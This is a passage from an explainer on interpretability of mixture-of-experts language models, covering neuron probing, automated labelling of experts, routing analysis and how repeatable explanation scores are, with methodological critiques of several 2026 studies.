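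Monet can also generate descriptions of its own experts. Park and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of the tokens that activated an expert, inserted the result into a prompt asking for the meaning of a word, and had the model complete the prompt. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", the descriptions included "A thin, flexible, and protective membrane" and a substance that "forms the outer layer of cells". These descriptions are roughly related to cartilage but too inaccurate to predict where the expert will be active. Park and colleagues did not score them against held-out activations.

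The Monet paper's quantitative evidence comes from removing all the experts for one academic subject and measuring the model's accuracy on exam questions. An expert counted as specialised in one of 14 subjects if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy in chemistry by 5.5 percentage points, and removing the biology experts lowered it in biology by 4.7 points, mostly with smaller effects on other subjects. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing the Python experts reduced the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 points and on problems in five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. By the same criterion, OLMoE had no specialised experts for any of the 14 subjects.

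These deletions show that groups of experts are specific to a subject, which is a weaker property than monosemanticity. An expert that handled both enzymes and bird migration would still count as a biology expert and pass the test. The chess scores set a much finer standard, because a neuron has to track one kind of piece on one square.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet scores badly because its routing scores depend on each other. An expert's score is the product of a score for its first half and a score for its second half. If the router activates experts (1, 1) and (2, 2), it must also activate (1, 2) and (2, 1), whether or not they are relevant. The design does impose this constraint, but they did not test whether it causes the low scores. Upcycling is another possible cause, if they trained Monet from scratch.

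### How k-sparse probing works

The largest comparison of neurons in trained MoE and dense models uses k-sparse probing, a method for finding neurons that represent a known concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and applied it to more than 100 features in dense language models.

Researchers first collect tokens with and without the concept, such as tokens that are verbs and tokens that aren't, and record every neuron's activation on each. They set some of the tokens aside for testing. On the rest, they compute the difference between each neuron's average activation on the two groups:

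dⱼ = |average of hⱼ with the concept − average of hⱼ without it|

Researchers keep the k neurons with the largest differences and train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from those neurons alone. The score is the probe's F1 on the test tokens. Repeating this for different values of k shows how widely the concept is spread across neurons. If a probe using one neuron scores as well as a probe using 64, the concept seems to have a dedicated neuron.

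If a probe scores high with many neurons but low with one, superposition could be the cause, but there are other explanations. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might have separate neurons for football players, hockey players and so on, each with a clear meaning, but no single neuron for athletes in general. A probe for athletes would then need several neurons even though none of them is polysemantic.

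A high score for a probe on one neuron doesn't establish that the neuron is monosemantic, because the probe tests it only on the tokens in the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in another phrase. They found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly, but on a much wider collection of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the dataset to affect the score.

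Precision and recall help to interpret neurons that match a concept imperfectly. High recall with low precision means that the neuron is active on most examples of the concept and on much else, so it may represent something broader or be polysemantic. Low recall with high precision suggests that it represents something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French in general.

### Comparing experts with dense layers

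Herbst and colleagues applied this method to six MoE models and six dense ones. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a system for typesetting mathematics), 20 elements of computer code, and ten simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons. They reported the result for the best layer, which in an MoE model is the layer containing the best-scoring expert.

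Each neuron's score is based on its raw activations, and only on the tokens that the router sent to the expert. This is meant to measure the representation inside the expert, after the router has coarsely sorted the tokens.

The MoE models scored higher than the dense models in all four groups of concepts. The gap was largest with a single neuron, where the experts often came close to a perfect F1 and the dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B also outscored OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that has about the same total number of parameters but uses seven times as many on each token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than overall capacity, is the main reason the experts' neurons are more monosemantic, though they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

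Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, with a quarter of its experts active, scored higher than the dense models but lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 6% active. This trend comes from six models that also differ in many other ways, including training data and expert size (14,336 neurons per expert in Mixtral and 768 in Qwen3).

### The effect of choosing the best expert

In these results, MoE models usually contain an expert with one neuron that identifies the concept among the tokens that expert receives. Whether this means their neurons are generally less polysemantic depends on how many candidates the search covered.

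| Model | Share of experts active | Layers or experts probed | Neurons in each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 11,008 | 352,256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 14,336 | 3,670,016 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 768 | 4,718,592 |

For each concept, OLMoE has 32 times as many probes and three times as many neurons to choose from as OLMo-7B. Matching the total number of parameters doesn't remove this difference. The trend with routing sparsity has the same problem, since Qwen3 has 24 times as many experts as Mixtral.

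Comparing more candidates can raise the best score by chance. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing the best expert, so they apparently used the test score both to choose the expert and to report the result. The filter also makes the experts' scores noisier. The average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the tokens, which leaves about 156 for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

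A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every probe in both models has a true accuracy of 85%, with a typical sampling error of about 2.9 percentage points for the expert and 1.0 for the dense layer. On average, the best of 1,024 independent results is above the true value by about 3.2 times the sampling error, and the best of 32 by about 2.1 times. The MoE model would appear to score 94% and the dense model 87%, even though their neurons were equally good. The real bias is probably smaller, because some experts are much better than others and only the best few are likely to produce the top score.

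The filter can also change the balance between tokens with and without the concept. A probe that always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of test tokens that have the concept, so its F1 is

2π / (1 + π)

A probe that ignores the neurons and labels every token as having the concept gets an F1 of 0.67 on the original balanced data. If the router sends an expert mostly tokens that have the concept, so that π is 0.9, the same probe gets 0.95. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the data after filtering, and choosing the highest F1 would favour such experts. In those cases, the score reflects the router's selectivity rather than the neuron's.

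The filter also removes a kind of error that lowers the scores of dense models. Suppose an expert receives 300 of the 2,500 tokens that have the concept, and one of its neurons is active on 285 of them and on 15 tokens without it. The neuron's F1 on the tokens that the expert receives is 0.95. If the test also included the other 2,200 tokens with the concept, on which the scaled activation is zero, the F1 would be only 0.20. The first figure is the right one for judging whether the neuron is clean within its expert, but it isn't equivalent to a dense neuron's score, which is measured against all 2,500 tokens.

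### Controls that would settle the question

Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Researchers could choose the best expert on one set of tokens and report its score on another. They could also repeat the search with shuffled labels to see how high the best score gets by chance. For every expert they select, they could report the F1 of always answering yes.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could divide each dense layer into random groups of 1,024 neurons and probe each group as if it were an expert. OLMo-7B would provide ten full groups per layer, or 320 in total, to compare with 320 random experts from OLMoE. They could test each dense group on exactly the tokens that the router sent to one of those experts. Both sides would then have the same number of candidate neurons, the same amount of data and the same balance of labels. If the experts still scored higher with one neuron,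 the result would be much better evidence that their neurons are cleaner.

This would still leave differences in training, and testing those requires training new models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran such an experiment in *Sparse Transformer*, although their model isn't an MoE. They trained small language models on children's stories, including one with 8,192 neurons per layer that keeps only the eight most active on each token. They scored 100 neurons from each model by asking GPT-4o-mini to tell activating from non-activating passages. Because the neurons were chosen at random, the result doesn't depend on finding the best one.

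The sparse model scored 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, and a narrower dense model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605. The comparison at equal width suggests that sparse activation matters more than the number of neurons. Part of the difference may come from the test, since Paulo and colleagues found that ordinary neurons also score higher if only the most active ones on each token count as active. Scoring the dense model with the same cut-off would show how much of the difference this explains.

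These results agree with the large effect of ReLU in MoE-X, but they concern sparsity among individual neurons. A standard MoE model switches neurons on and off in whole blocks, and most neurons in the selected blocks can be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues regard the active units of MoE models as still polysemantic. To isolate the effect of routing, researchers would need to train an MoE model and a dense model on the same data, with the same number of neurons and similar loss, and score random neurons from both.

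## Scoring a whole expert

An expert's output is a vector, with 2,048 coordinates in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the expert has no single activation to predict as a neuron does. To score a description of a whole expert, researchers first have to choose a single number to represent how active the expert is.

### What counts as activity

The simplest measure of an expert's activation is whether the router selected it. This is easy to record but too coarse for picking out examples. The average expert in OLMoE-1B-7B runs on one token in eight. If selection were independent from token to token, such an expert would run at least once in 98.6% of 32-token texts, so almost every text would count as active.

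The routing weight gᵢ(x) at least separates strong selections from weak ones. But the router sets it before the expert computes anything, and an expert with a large weight may still output a vector close to zero.

A third measure is gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector. This is the length of the expert's contribution to the residual stream. In this invented example, the routing weight and the contribution length rank the first two tokens in opposite orders.

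| Token | Selected | Routing weight | Length of output | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | yes | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| C | no | 0 | – | 0 |

Herbst and colleagues use an expert's contribution because the expert can affect the model's prediction only through the vector it adds. They decided against summing its neurons' activations, since large activations may not produce a large output.

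Their pipeline ranks texts, so each text s needs one score, and they take the maximum over its tokens:

score(s, Eᵢ) = max gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, over all tokens x in s

A high-ranking text therefore contains at least one token on which the expert contributes strongly. Averaging over tokens would work badly for an expert that acts on only one token in a passage, such as a closing bracket.

The length of a contribution leaves out its direction. Two contributions of equal length can promote opposite words, and an expert that added the same large vector to every token would look highly active everywhere. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, use a measure that keeps the direction. They trained SAEs on the output y of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When a latent is active, its activation is

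w · y + b = Σ gᵢ (w · Eᵢ(x)) + b

where w and b are the latent's learned weights and constant. The activation splits exactly into one term per expert, plus the constant. Zhuo and colleagues keep the positive terms and express each as a share of their total. In layer 30, the largest share averaged 51%, whereas the largest routing weight averaged only 23%.

Routing weights therefore seem to understate how unevenly experts contribute to a given latent. Some of the gap would appear even if the experts' outputs were unrelated to the latents, because multiplying the weights by random numbers and sorting the results tends to raise the top share. A comparison with random directions would measure this effect. The split is also exact only for the latents, and the SAE for layer 30 leaves 25% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained.

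### From top texts to a one-sentence label

Herbst and colleagues drew one random 32-token text from each document in a version of the Pile without its copyrighted material. They stopped at 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 texts, and kept the 40 highest-scoring texts for each expert. They split these 40 at random, giving 20 to the explainer, using 10 as positive examples in the expert's own test, and using 10 as negative examples for other experts in the same layer.

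The explainer, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, receives each text with the expert's tokens marked. It also receives up to five tokens with the largest contributions and, for each, the three tokens that the expert promotes most. Researchers find the promoted tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. The promoted tokens show the expert's effect as well as its input. If an expert is active on "New" and promotes "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey", it probably completes names. The explainer returns a label of 3 to 12 words.

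The same model then acts as the scorer for the 20 test texts. The task is detection, not simulation, so the score can't show whether the label distinguishes strong contributions from weak ones. The test is also partly fuzzing, because the prompt marks the active tokens and the scorer is asked to judge them as well as the topic.

The ten positives are as extreme as the explainer's examples, since both come from the same 40 texts. Those texts are the top 0.06% of the sample, while an average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. A high score shows that the label fits the expert's strongest contributions, but the test contains almost none of its ordinary ones.

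### What an F1 of 0.8 means

Herbst and colleagues scored every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly 1,100 experts in total. Most had an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3's experts often exceeded 0.9.

A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.67 on balanced data, which makes these numbers look less impressive. In the table, a hit is a positive that the scorer accepts and a false alarm is a negative that it accepts.

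| Hits out of 10 | False alarms out of 10 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A label can reach 0.80 even if the scorer matches it to half of the texts from other experts. Changing one answer, which reduces the hits from nine to eight, lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.80.

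Twenty texts are therefore too few to rank individual experts. Suppose the scorer would accept 85% of an expert's top texts and 15% of the top texts of other experts. The F1 should be about 0.85, but with ten texts of each kind it would typically be off by about 0.08 and could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.69 to 1. An expert that scores 0.80 may therefore have as good a label as one that scores 0.90.

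Averages are much more precise. If the errors are independent, the mean over the 512 OLMoE experts has a sampling error below 0.01, which is enough for comparing layers or models. But all the tests draw their positive examples from the expert's strongest texts, and scoring more experts doesn't correct that flaw.

Herbst and colleagues report that average scores were higher in models with sparser routing. That trend comes from three models, two of which hardly differ in sparsity, so it is in effect a comparison between Qwen3 and the other two. OLMoE runs 12.5% of its experts on each token, and ERNIE runs about 12% if its two permanently active experts are counted.

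### Good labels, vague labels and failures

The most convincing label, with an F1 of 1, describes an expert in OLMoE's last layer that closes mathematical expressions in LaTeX by predicting closing braces. Other labels name the suffixes of chemical and biological terms, citations in patents and court cases, and the rules of role-playing games (F1 0.82). One expert in Qwen3 responds to Iranian administrative geography.

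A good score doesn't guarantee that the label names the right property. An expert in layer 9 of OLMoE got the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African" and an F1 of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues examined it more closely and concluded that it detects patterns of letters. It is most active on fragments such as "iy" and "az", promotes similar-looking fragments, and also responds to part of "GuruFocus.com". Names from the regions in the label often contain such fragments, so the two descriptions nearly coincide in the top texts.

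Many other labels are too vague to identify an expert. In layer 4 of ERNIE, more than 20 of the 64 labels describe fragments inside words, mostly in proper nouns or technical terms. One is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and several others differ from it only in wording. Such labels can still score well on the test. If a label fits 12 of the 63 other experts in the layer equally well, ten random negatives will include about two false alarms on average, and with ten hits the F1 will still be about 0.91.

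Labels that are too narrow score much lower. Herbst and colleagues analysed five failures, with F1 scores from 0.18 to 0.46, and in three, precision was perfect but recall was 0.3 or lower. One expert in OLMoE's last layer is active before verbs of all kinds. A few of its examples contained words like "defeat" and "prevail", so the explainer labelled it as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. The scorer rejected texts with "pull", "call" and "raise", and the label scored 0.18. An expert in Qwen3 that is active on explanations and hypothetical reasoning got a label about philosophical, legal and logical propositions, apparently because the examples mentioned Socrates and Murphy's law.

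In these cases the expert may well have one coherent role that the explainer missed. Another failure is harder to interpret. Eleven of the expert's 20 examples were the "i" in "i.e.", and the label mentioned only abbreviations. The others included the first letters of "jungle" and "Nissen" and pieces of file paths and web addresses. One could describe all 20 as "the beginning of a string" or call the expert polysemantic.

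### A test on ordinary routed text

In October 2026, Lasy and colleagues gave the same labelling method a harder test. A positive is any passage in which the router sends at least one token to the expert, not just one of the expert's strongest texts, and a negative is one in which it sends none. They used 15 positives and 85 negatives per expert, because 15% is close to the share of tokens an expert receives in the two models they studied. Their scorer also has stricter instructions and must not accept a text just because it shares a word with the description.

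With these proportions, always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.26. Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, it did slightly worse than a lookup table of the 100 tokens that most often occur with each expert (0.342), and 19% of the experts scored zero because their descriptions were too narrow.

The change in proportions accounts for part of the drop. A scorer that accepts 90% of positives and 20% of negatives has an F1 of 0.86 on the balanced test and 0.59 on the new one. The rest of the drop, to 0.305, must come from other differences, such as the choice of positives, the stricter scorer and the different language models. Lasy and colleagues say that the absolute scores aren't comparable.

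Another difference is that the new test checks whether a description predicts when the router selects an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the tokens on which the expert contributes most. An expert could have a coherent role where its contributions are large and still run on a lot of text where it adds little. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions from texts with the highest routing weights scored 0.417, against 0.383 for descriptions from texts with the largest contributions. This doesn't show that routing weight is a better measure of activity in general, because the test was about routing, and the contribution-based method also used the logit lens and a different prompt.

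*RouterInterp*, Lasy and colleagues' method, starts from SAE latents instead of top texts. For each token, they compute how far an expert's router score is above or below the cutoff for selection. They then estimate how much removing each active latent would shrink this margin, and keep the 45 latents whose support is most specific to that expert. For each of these latents, they give the explainer passages where the latent is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. The explainer merges similar groups and describes each distinct pattern that remains.

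These descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. In a check on 150 examples, the scorer agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

The higher scores are evidence against monosemantic experts, because the descriptions are long lists. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. As with neurons, a description that names every meaning can predict a polysemantic expert's activations well. The relevant measure for an expert is how much of the score remains when the description has to be short. On gpt-oss-20b, the score rose steeply with the first few latents and then flattened. Increasing the latents from 25 to 45 added about 90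 tokens to the description and only 0.03 to the score.

### The specialization score

Herbst and colleagues also measure specialization without any labels. They divide the model's vocabulary into k clusters by grouping the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token, so that words with similar vectors share a cluster. For an expert, P(c) is the share of its tokens that fall in cluster c, and Q(c) is the average of that share over all experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

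S = ½ Σ P(c) log₂[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c)/M(c)]

where M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 if the expert's tokens have the same distribution as the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions share no cluster.

An expert with few tokens would differ from the layer's average by chance. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from that average, and subtract its expected score from the real expert's. They calculate the score twice, once for the tokens the router sends to the expert (routing specialization) and once for the tokens the expert promotes (functional specialization). They use five values of k, from 10 to 5,000.

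Scoring a whole expert is meant to settle a dispute about what experts specialise in. Some researchers think experts cover broad subjects such as biology or code, and others think they respond to particular tokens or simple syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts instead perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Their main evidence is that functional specialization rises sharply in the late layers of OLMoE and is much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

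But some of that difference comes from the formula, because splitting a cluster into smaller ones can never lower the divergence. In this invented example, the layer's average divides equally among words about bees, cells, loans and courts. The words about bees and cells form a large biology cluster, and those about loans and courts form a large society cluster.

| Words the expert promotes | Score with 2 large clusters | Score with 4 small clusters |
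|---|---|---|
| Bees and cells | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Bees only | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Bees and loans | 0 | 0.31 |

A rise from large clusters to small ones shows that the expert is narrower than the large clusters, but not that it performs a task, because an expert on bees alone also produces a rise. The expert in the last row could be a task expert whose words occur across subjects, or it could equally be polysemantic, with two unrelated roles.

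The same ambiguity appears in three OLMoE experts that Herbst and colleagues examined in detail.

| Expert | Routing, k = 10 | Routing, k = 5,000 | Functional, k = 10 | Functional, k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first expert performs a formatting task and the second completes the vocabulary of one subject, yet their scores follow nearly the same pattern. The score is good evidence that both experts receive fairly general tokens and promote a narrow set, but weaker evidence on whether that set belongs to a task or a small subject. The large clusters also don't always match what people mean by a domain. With ten clusters, one consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth". Zhuo and colleagues add that the number of clusters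 comes from a short preset list, so the score can only identify the preset that fits best, not the model's own level of detail.

### Domains, tokens and narrow fields

Other researchers agree that neither older view is sufficient. Lasy and colleagues tested the domain view on gpt-oss-20b with 16 sources of text, including scientific papers, code and medical abstracts. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to that source's share of the corpus, with a few strong exceptions. If each expert covered one domain, most experts would have received almost no tokens from a given source, and a few would have received many times their share.

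The token-level view doesn't fully account for context. In a model with 1,024 experts per layer, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that 86% of the experts that processed "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. This is a single word in an unusual model, but *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 18 groups of text. It compared the neurons selected for different domains, first using all tokens and then using only those that occur in every group. In OLMoE, the overlap between domains rose from 24% to 48%, so shared tokens explain part of what domains have in common. But the same tokens still selected different neurons in different domains. The paper locates this remaining domain dependence in specialised neurons inside experts that serve several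 domains.

Zhuo and colleagues give the most detailed account of what experts contribute. They count an expert as dominating a latent if its average share of the latent's activation, relative to all 128 experts, is at least 20%. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62% of the roughly one million latents had exactly one dominant expert, and most pairs of experts shared almost none of the latents they dominated. GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 of each expert's latents and then wrote a label for the expert from the most frequent words in those descriptions.

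The labels fall into broad domains with narrower fields inside them. Computing has 28 experts, including one for Java and another for web pages. Mathematics has separate experts for geometry and for arithmetic and algebra. For four such experts, GPT-5.5 judged that 59% to 87% of the latents fitted the expert's theme, compared with 2% to 7% of latents from other experts. About 36 experts deal with things like punctuation, document structure and names rather than a subject, so a test based on subject labels would miss them.

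But many of the 128 labels join themes that have little to do with each other, such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The experts are probably even more mixed than their labels show, because GPT-5.5 has only nine words for each label and must drop lesser themes that don't fit. The four themes with measured shares also came from experts with unusually clear labels. These results support specialization more strongly than monosemanticity, because the latents an expert dominates can still fall into several unrelated groups.

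### Following experts across layers

Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret the sequence of experts that a token passes through instead of single experts.

Their argument starts with the router. It computes a score for each expert by multiplying a matrix R by the hidden state h, the vector in the residual stream at that point. Because this operation is linear, the hidden state splits exactly into two perpendicular parts:

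h = h_visible + h_blind, where R h_blind = 0

The visible part lies in the space spanned by the rows of R, and it alone determines which experts the router selects. The selected experts still process the blind part. R has one row per expert, so the visible part in gpt-oss-20b has at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions.

In six MoE models, a simple classifier predicted the current layer's top expert from the visible part about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Using the blind part instead raised accuracy for the next layer to between 65% and 75%. Ye and colleagues infer that each layer's experts turn blind information into the signal that controls the next layer's routing. They also found that the blind part carries most of the information about the language, the token and its position, particularly in the middle layers. The blind part has far more dimensions, though,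 so we would expect it to carry more information of nearly any kind.

Each routing decision is coarse, since gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts per layer. But successive layers sort tokens by different criteria, so a sequence of decisions can be much more specific. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert at each of layers 8 to 16 for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens whose top experts matched at all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

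These examples are striking, but dividing data more finely usually produces more uniform groups, whatever the model does. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. Showing that paths are better units than experts would require comparing paths with equally small groups formed in some other way.

Ye and colleagues make one such comparison, between the parts of the hidden state. They sorted the visible parts of the tokens into 32 clusters at each layer and grouped the tokens that fell in the same clusters throughout layers 8 to 16. They did the same with the blind parts and the full hidden states. They then sampled 100 groups of each type and removed any that an automated scorer couldn't interpret.

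At least 95% of the groups passed the screening, whichever part of the hidden state they came from, so it didn't show that the visible part gives more coherent groups. The groups differed in how many different tokens they contained. A sample of ten tokens from one group included an average of 4.3 different tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the full state and 1.1 for the blind part. A typical sample from a blind group was the same token ten times, which is easy to describe but trivial.

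This is good evidence that routing groups tokens by something more abstract than their spelling. It isn't evidence that the groups are more monosemantic, although Ye and colleagues describe it that way. A group of ten identical tokens already has one clear description, so greater variety doesn't make a group more coherent.

### Which findings conflict

Herbst and colleagues treat experts as coherent units that one sentence can describe, while Lasy and colleagues and Ye and colleagues consider them polysemantic. The evidence on each side comes from different parts of an expert's activity. An expert could contribute most strongly to text on role-playing games and still run on thousands of unrelated passages, so a label about role-playing games would fit its strongest contributions but not those other passages. Results on ordinary routed text are better evidence of whether a whole expert is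 monosemantic, because they cover much more of what the expert does.

Several other findings are more compatible than the papers' conclusions suggest. In case studies of late-layer experts, Herbst and colleagues found little specialization in the tokens routed to them, which agrees with the view that an expert's inputs are mixed. Their case for coherence is based mainly on what the experts promote, which neither Lasy and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested. Zhuo and colleagues did examine experts' outputs, and found both clear specialists and experts with several themes.

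The claim about paths has not been tested against the claim about experts, because Ye and colleagues report no explanation score for either. A fair comparison would give single experts and paths descriptions of the same length, draw test texts from everything the router sends them, and include random groups of tokens as small as the path groups. Weighting each token by the expert's contribution would show whether experts look polysemantic only on tokens where they contribute very little.

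## Checking that a score is repeatable and comes from the explanation

A unit's explanation score depends on the texts and models used to compute it, as well as on the unit. Comparing units by their scores makes sense only if a run with other reasonable texts and models would give similar results. Even a repeatable score can mislead, because a scorer might guess the answers from clues in the test items instead of using the description, and a unit might be easy to describe even in a network that has learned nothing.

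### Measuring repeatability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between units:

ICC = σ²between / (σ²between + σ²within)

Here σ²between is the variance of the units' underlying scores, and σ²within is the variance of one unit's score from run to run. An ICC of 1 means each unit gets the same score in every run, while an ICC of 0 means a unit's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next.

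In this invented example, researchers score three latents twice, with a fresh draw of texts each time. The last two columns show two possible outcomes of the second draw.

| Latent | First draw | Second draw, repeatable | Second draw, not repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The second draw has the same average in both cases, so the average can't distinguish them. To estimate the ICC from k runs, researchers compute B, which is k times the variance of the latents' averages, and W, the average variance of a single latent's scores:

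ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

In the repeatable case, B is 0.127 and W is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.92. In the other case, B is 0.052 and W is 0.055, and the ICC is −0.03. The estimate can fall below zero because it subtracts the expected effect of noise.

Top-k overlap measures how much two rankings agree on the highest-scoring units. It is the number of units in both top-k lists divided by the number in either. For random lists drawn from N units, the overlap is about k/(2N − k), and the lift is the observed overlap divided by this value. With 250 latents, two random top-ten lists have an overlap of about 0.02. Two lists that share five latents have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33, and a lift of about 16.

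### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues applied both measures to SAE latents from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They scored the latents by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and made four kinds of change:

- the corpus: the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub code or C4, a collection of web pages
- the draw: five random sets of ten passages, taken from the 100 that most activate the latent
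- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description and three paraphrases

The table gives the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
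| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores barely depended on the wording but were not repeatable across draws. One latent got nearly the same description in all five draws and a detection score of 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The noise therefore seems to come from the test passages, and similar descriptions from two runs don't guarantee similar scores.

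The simulation result may not fully apply to the original method. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With more than 200 latents, independent draws should give averages within a few hundredths of each other, so something must have shifted the scores of many latents together. Such a shift lowers this version of the ICC, but a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing it would raise the ICC on Pythia only to about 0.1, which is still poor.

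The paper describes predictions for every token, but the simulation prompt it prints specifies one number per text. If each correlation used only 10 or 20 numbers, chance alone would typically move it by 0.2 to 0.3.

For detection, the small test set explains much of the problem. With ten activating and ten non-activating passages, changing one answer moves the score by 0.05, and within each draw the latents' scores on Pythia had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 to 0.06. An ICC will be low if the units hardly differ, even if the error in each score is modest. Averaging m draws raises the reliability to

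m · ICC / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC)

For detection on Pythia, researchers would need to average about 14 draws to reach 0.75.

Van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing alone, since even paraphrases changed its scores. But their average fuzzing scores on Pythia were only 0.53 to 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. Scores so close to chance contain little information that another run could reproduce. Paulo and colleagues obtained much higher fuzzing scores, so some of the unreliability may come from Van der Ben and colleagues' implementation.

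The good results for paraphrases should be read with some caution too, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring. Paraphrases written by another model might have changed the scores more.

A low ICC across corpora may reflect real differences in the text. A latent that responds to comments in computer code, for example, should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. Differences in text are a less convincing reason for disagreement between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The top ten latents by simulation score on those two corpora overlapped less than expected by chance, with a lift of 0.68. The corpus also determined which latents could be tested. In the Pile, 258 Pythia latents had at least one activating passage, compared with 215 in Wikipedia.

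### Pipeline choices compared with SAE architecture

Researchers often use explanation scores to argue that one SAE design is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the effect of pipeline choices with that of switching between three SAE architectures. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance they analysed, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%. Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. The paper's text and its full table give somewhat different percentages, but both support the conclusion that pipeline choices together outweigh architecture for every score and both models.

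This is a serious problem for comparing scores from different papers. It is less serious within a study that scores every SAE with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, because those choices affect all the SAEs. Averaging over hundreds of latents also removes much of the noise in individual scores. But even under matched conditions, the differences between architectures were small and depended on which score was used. Two architectures differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing.

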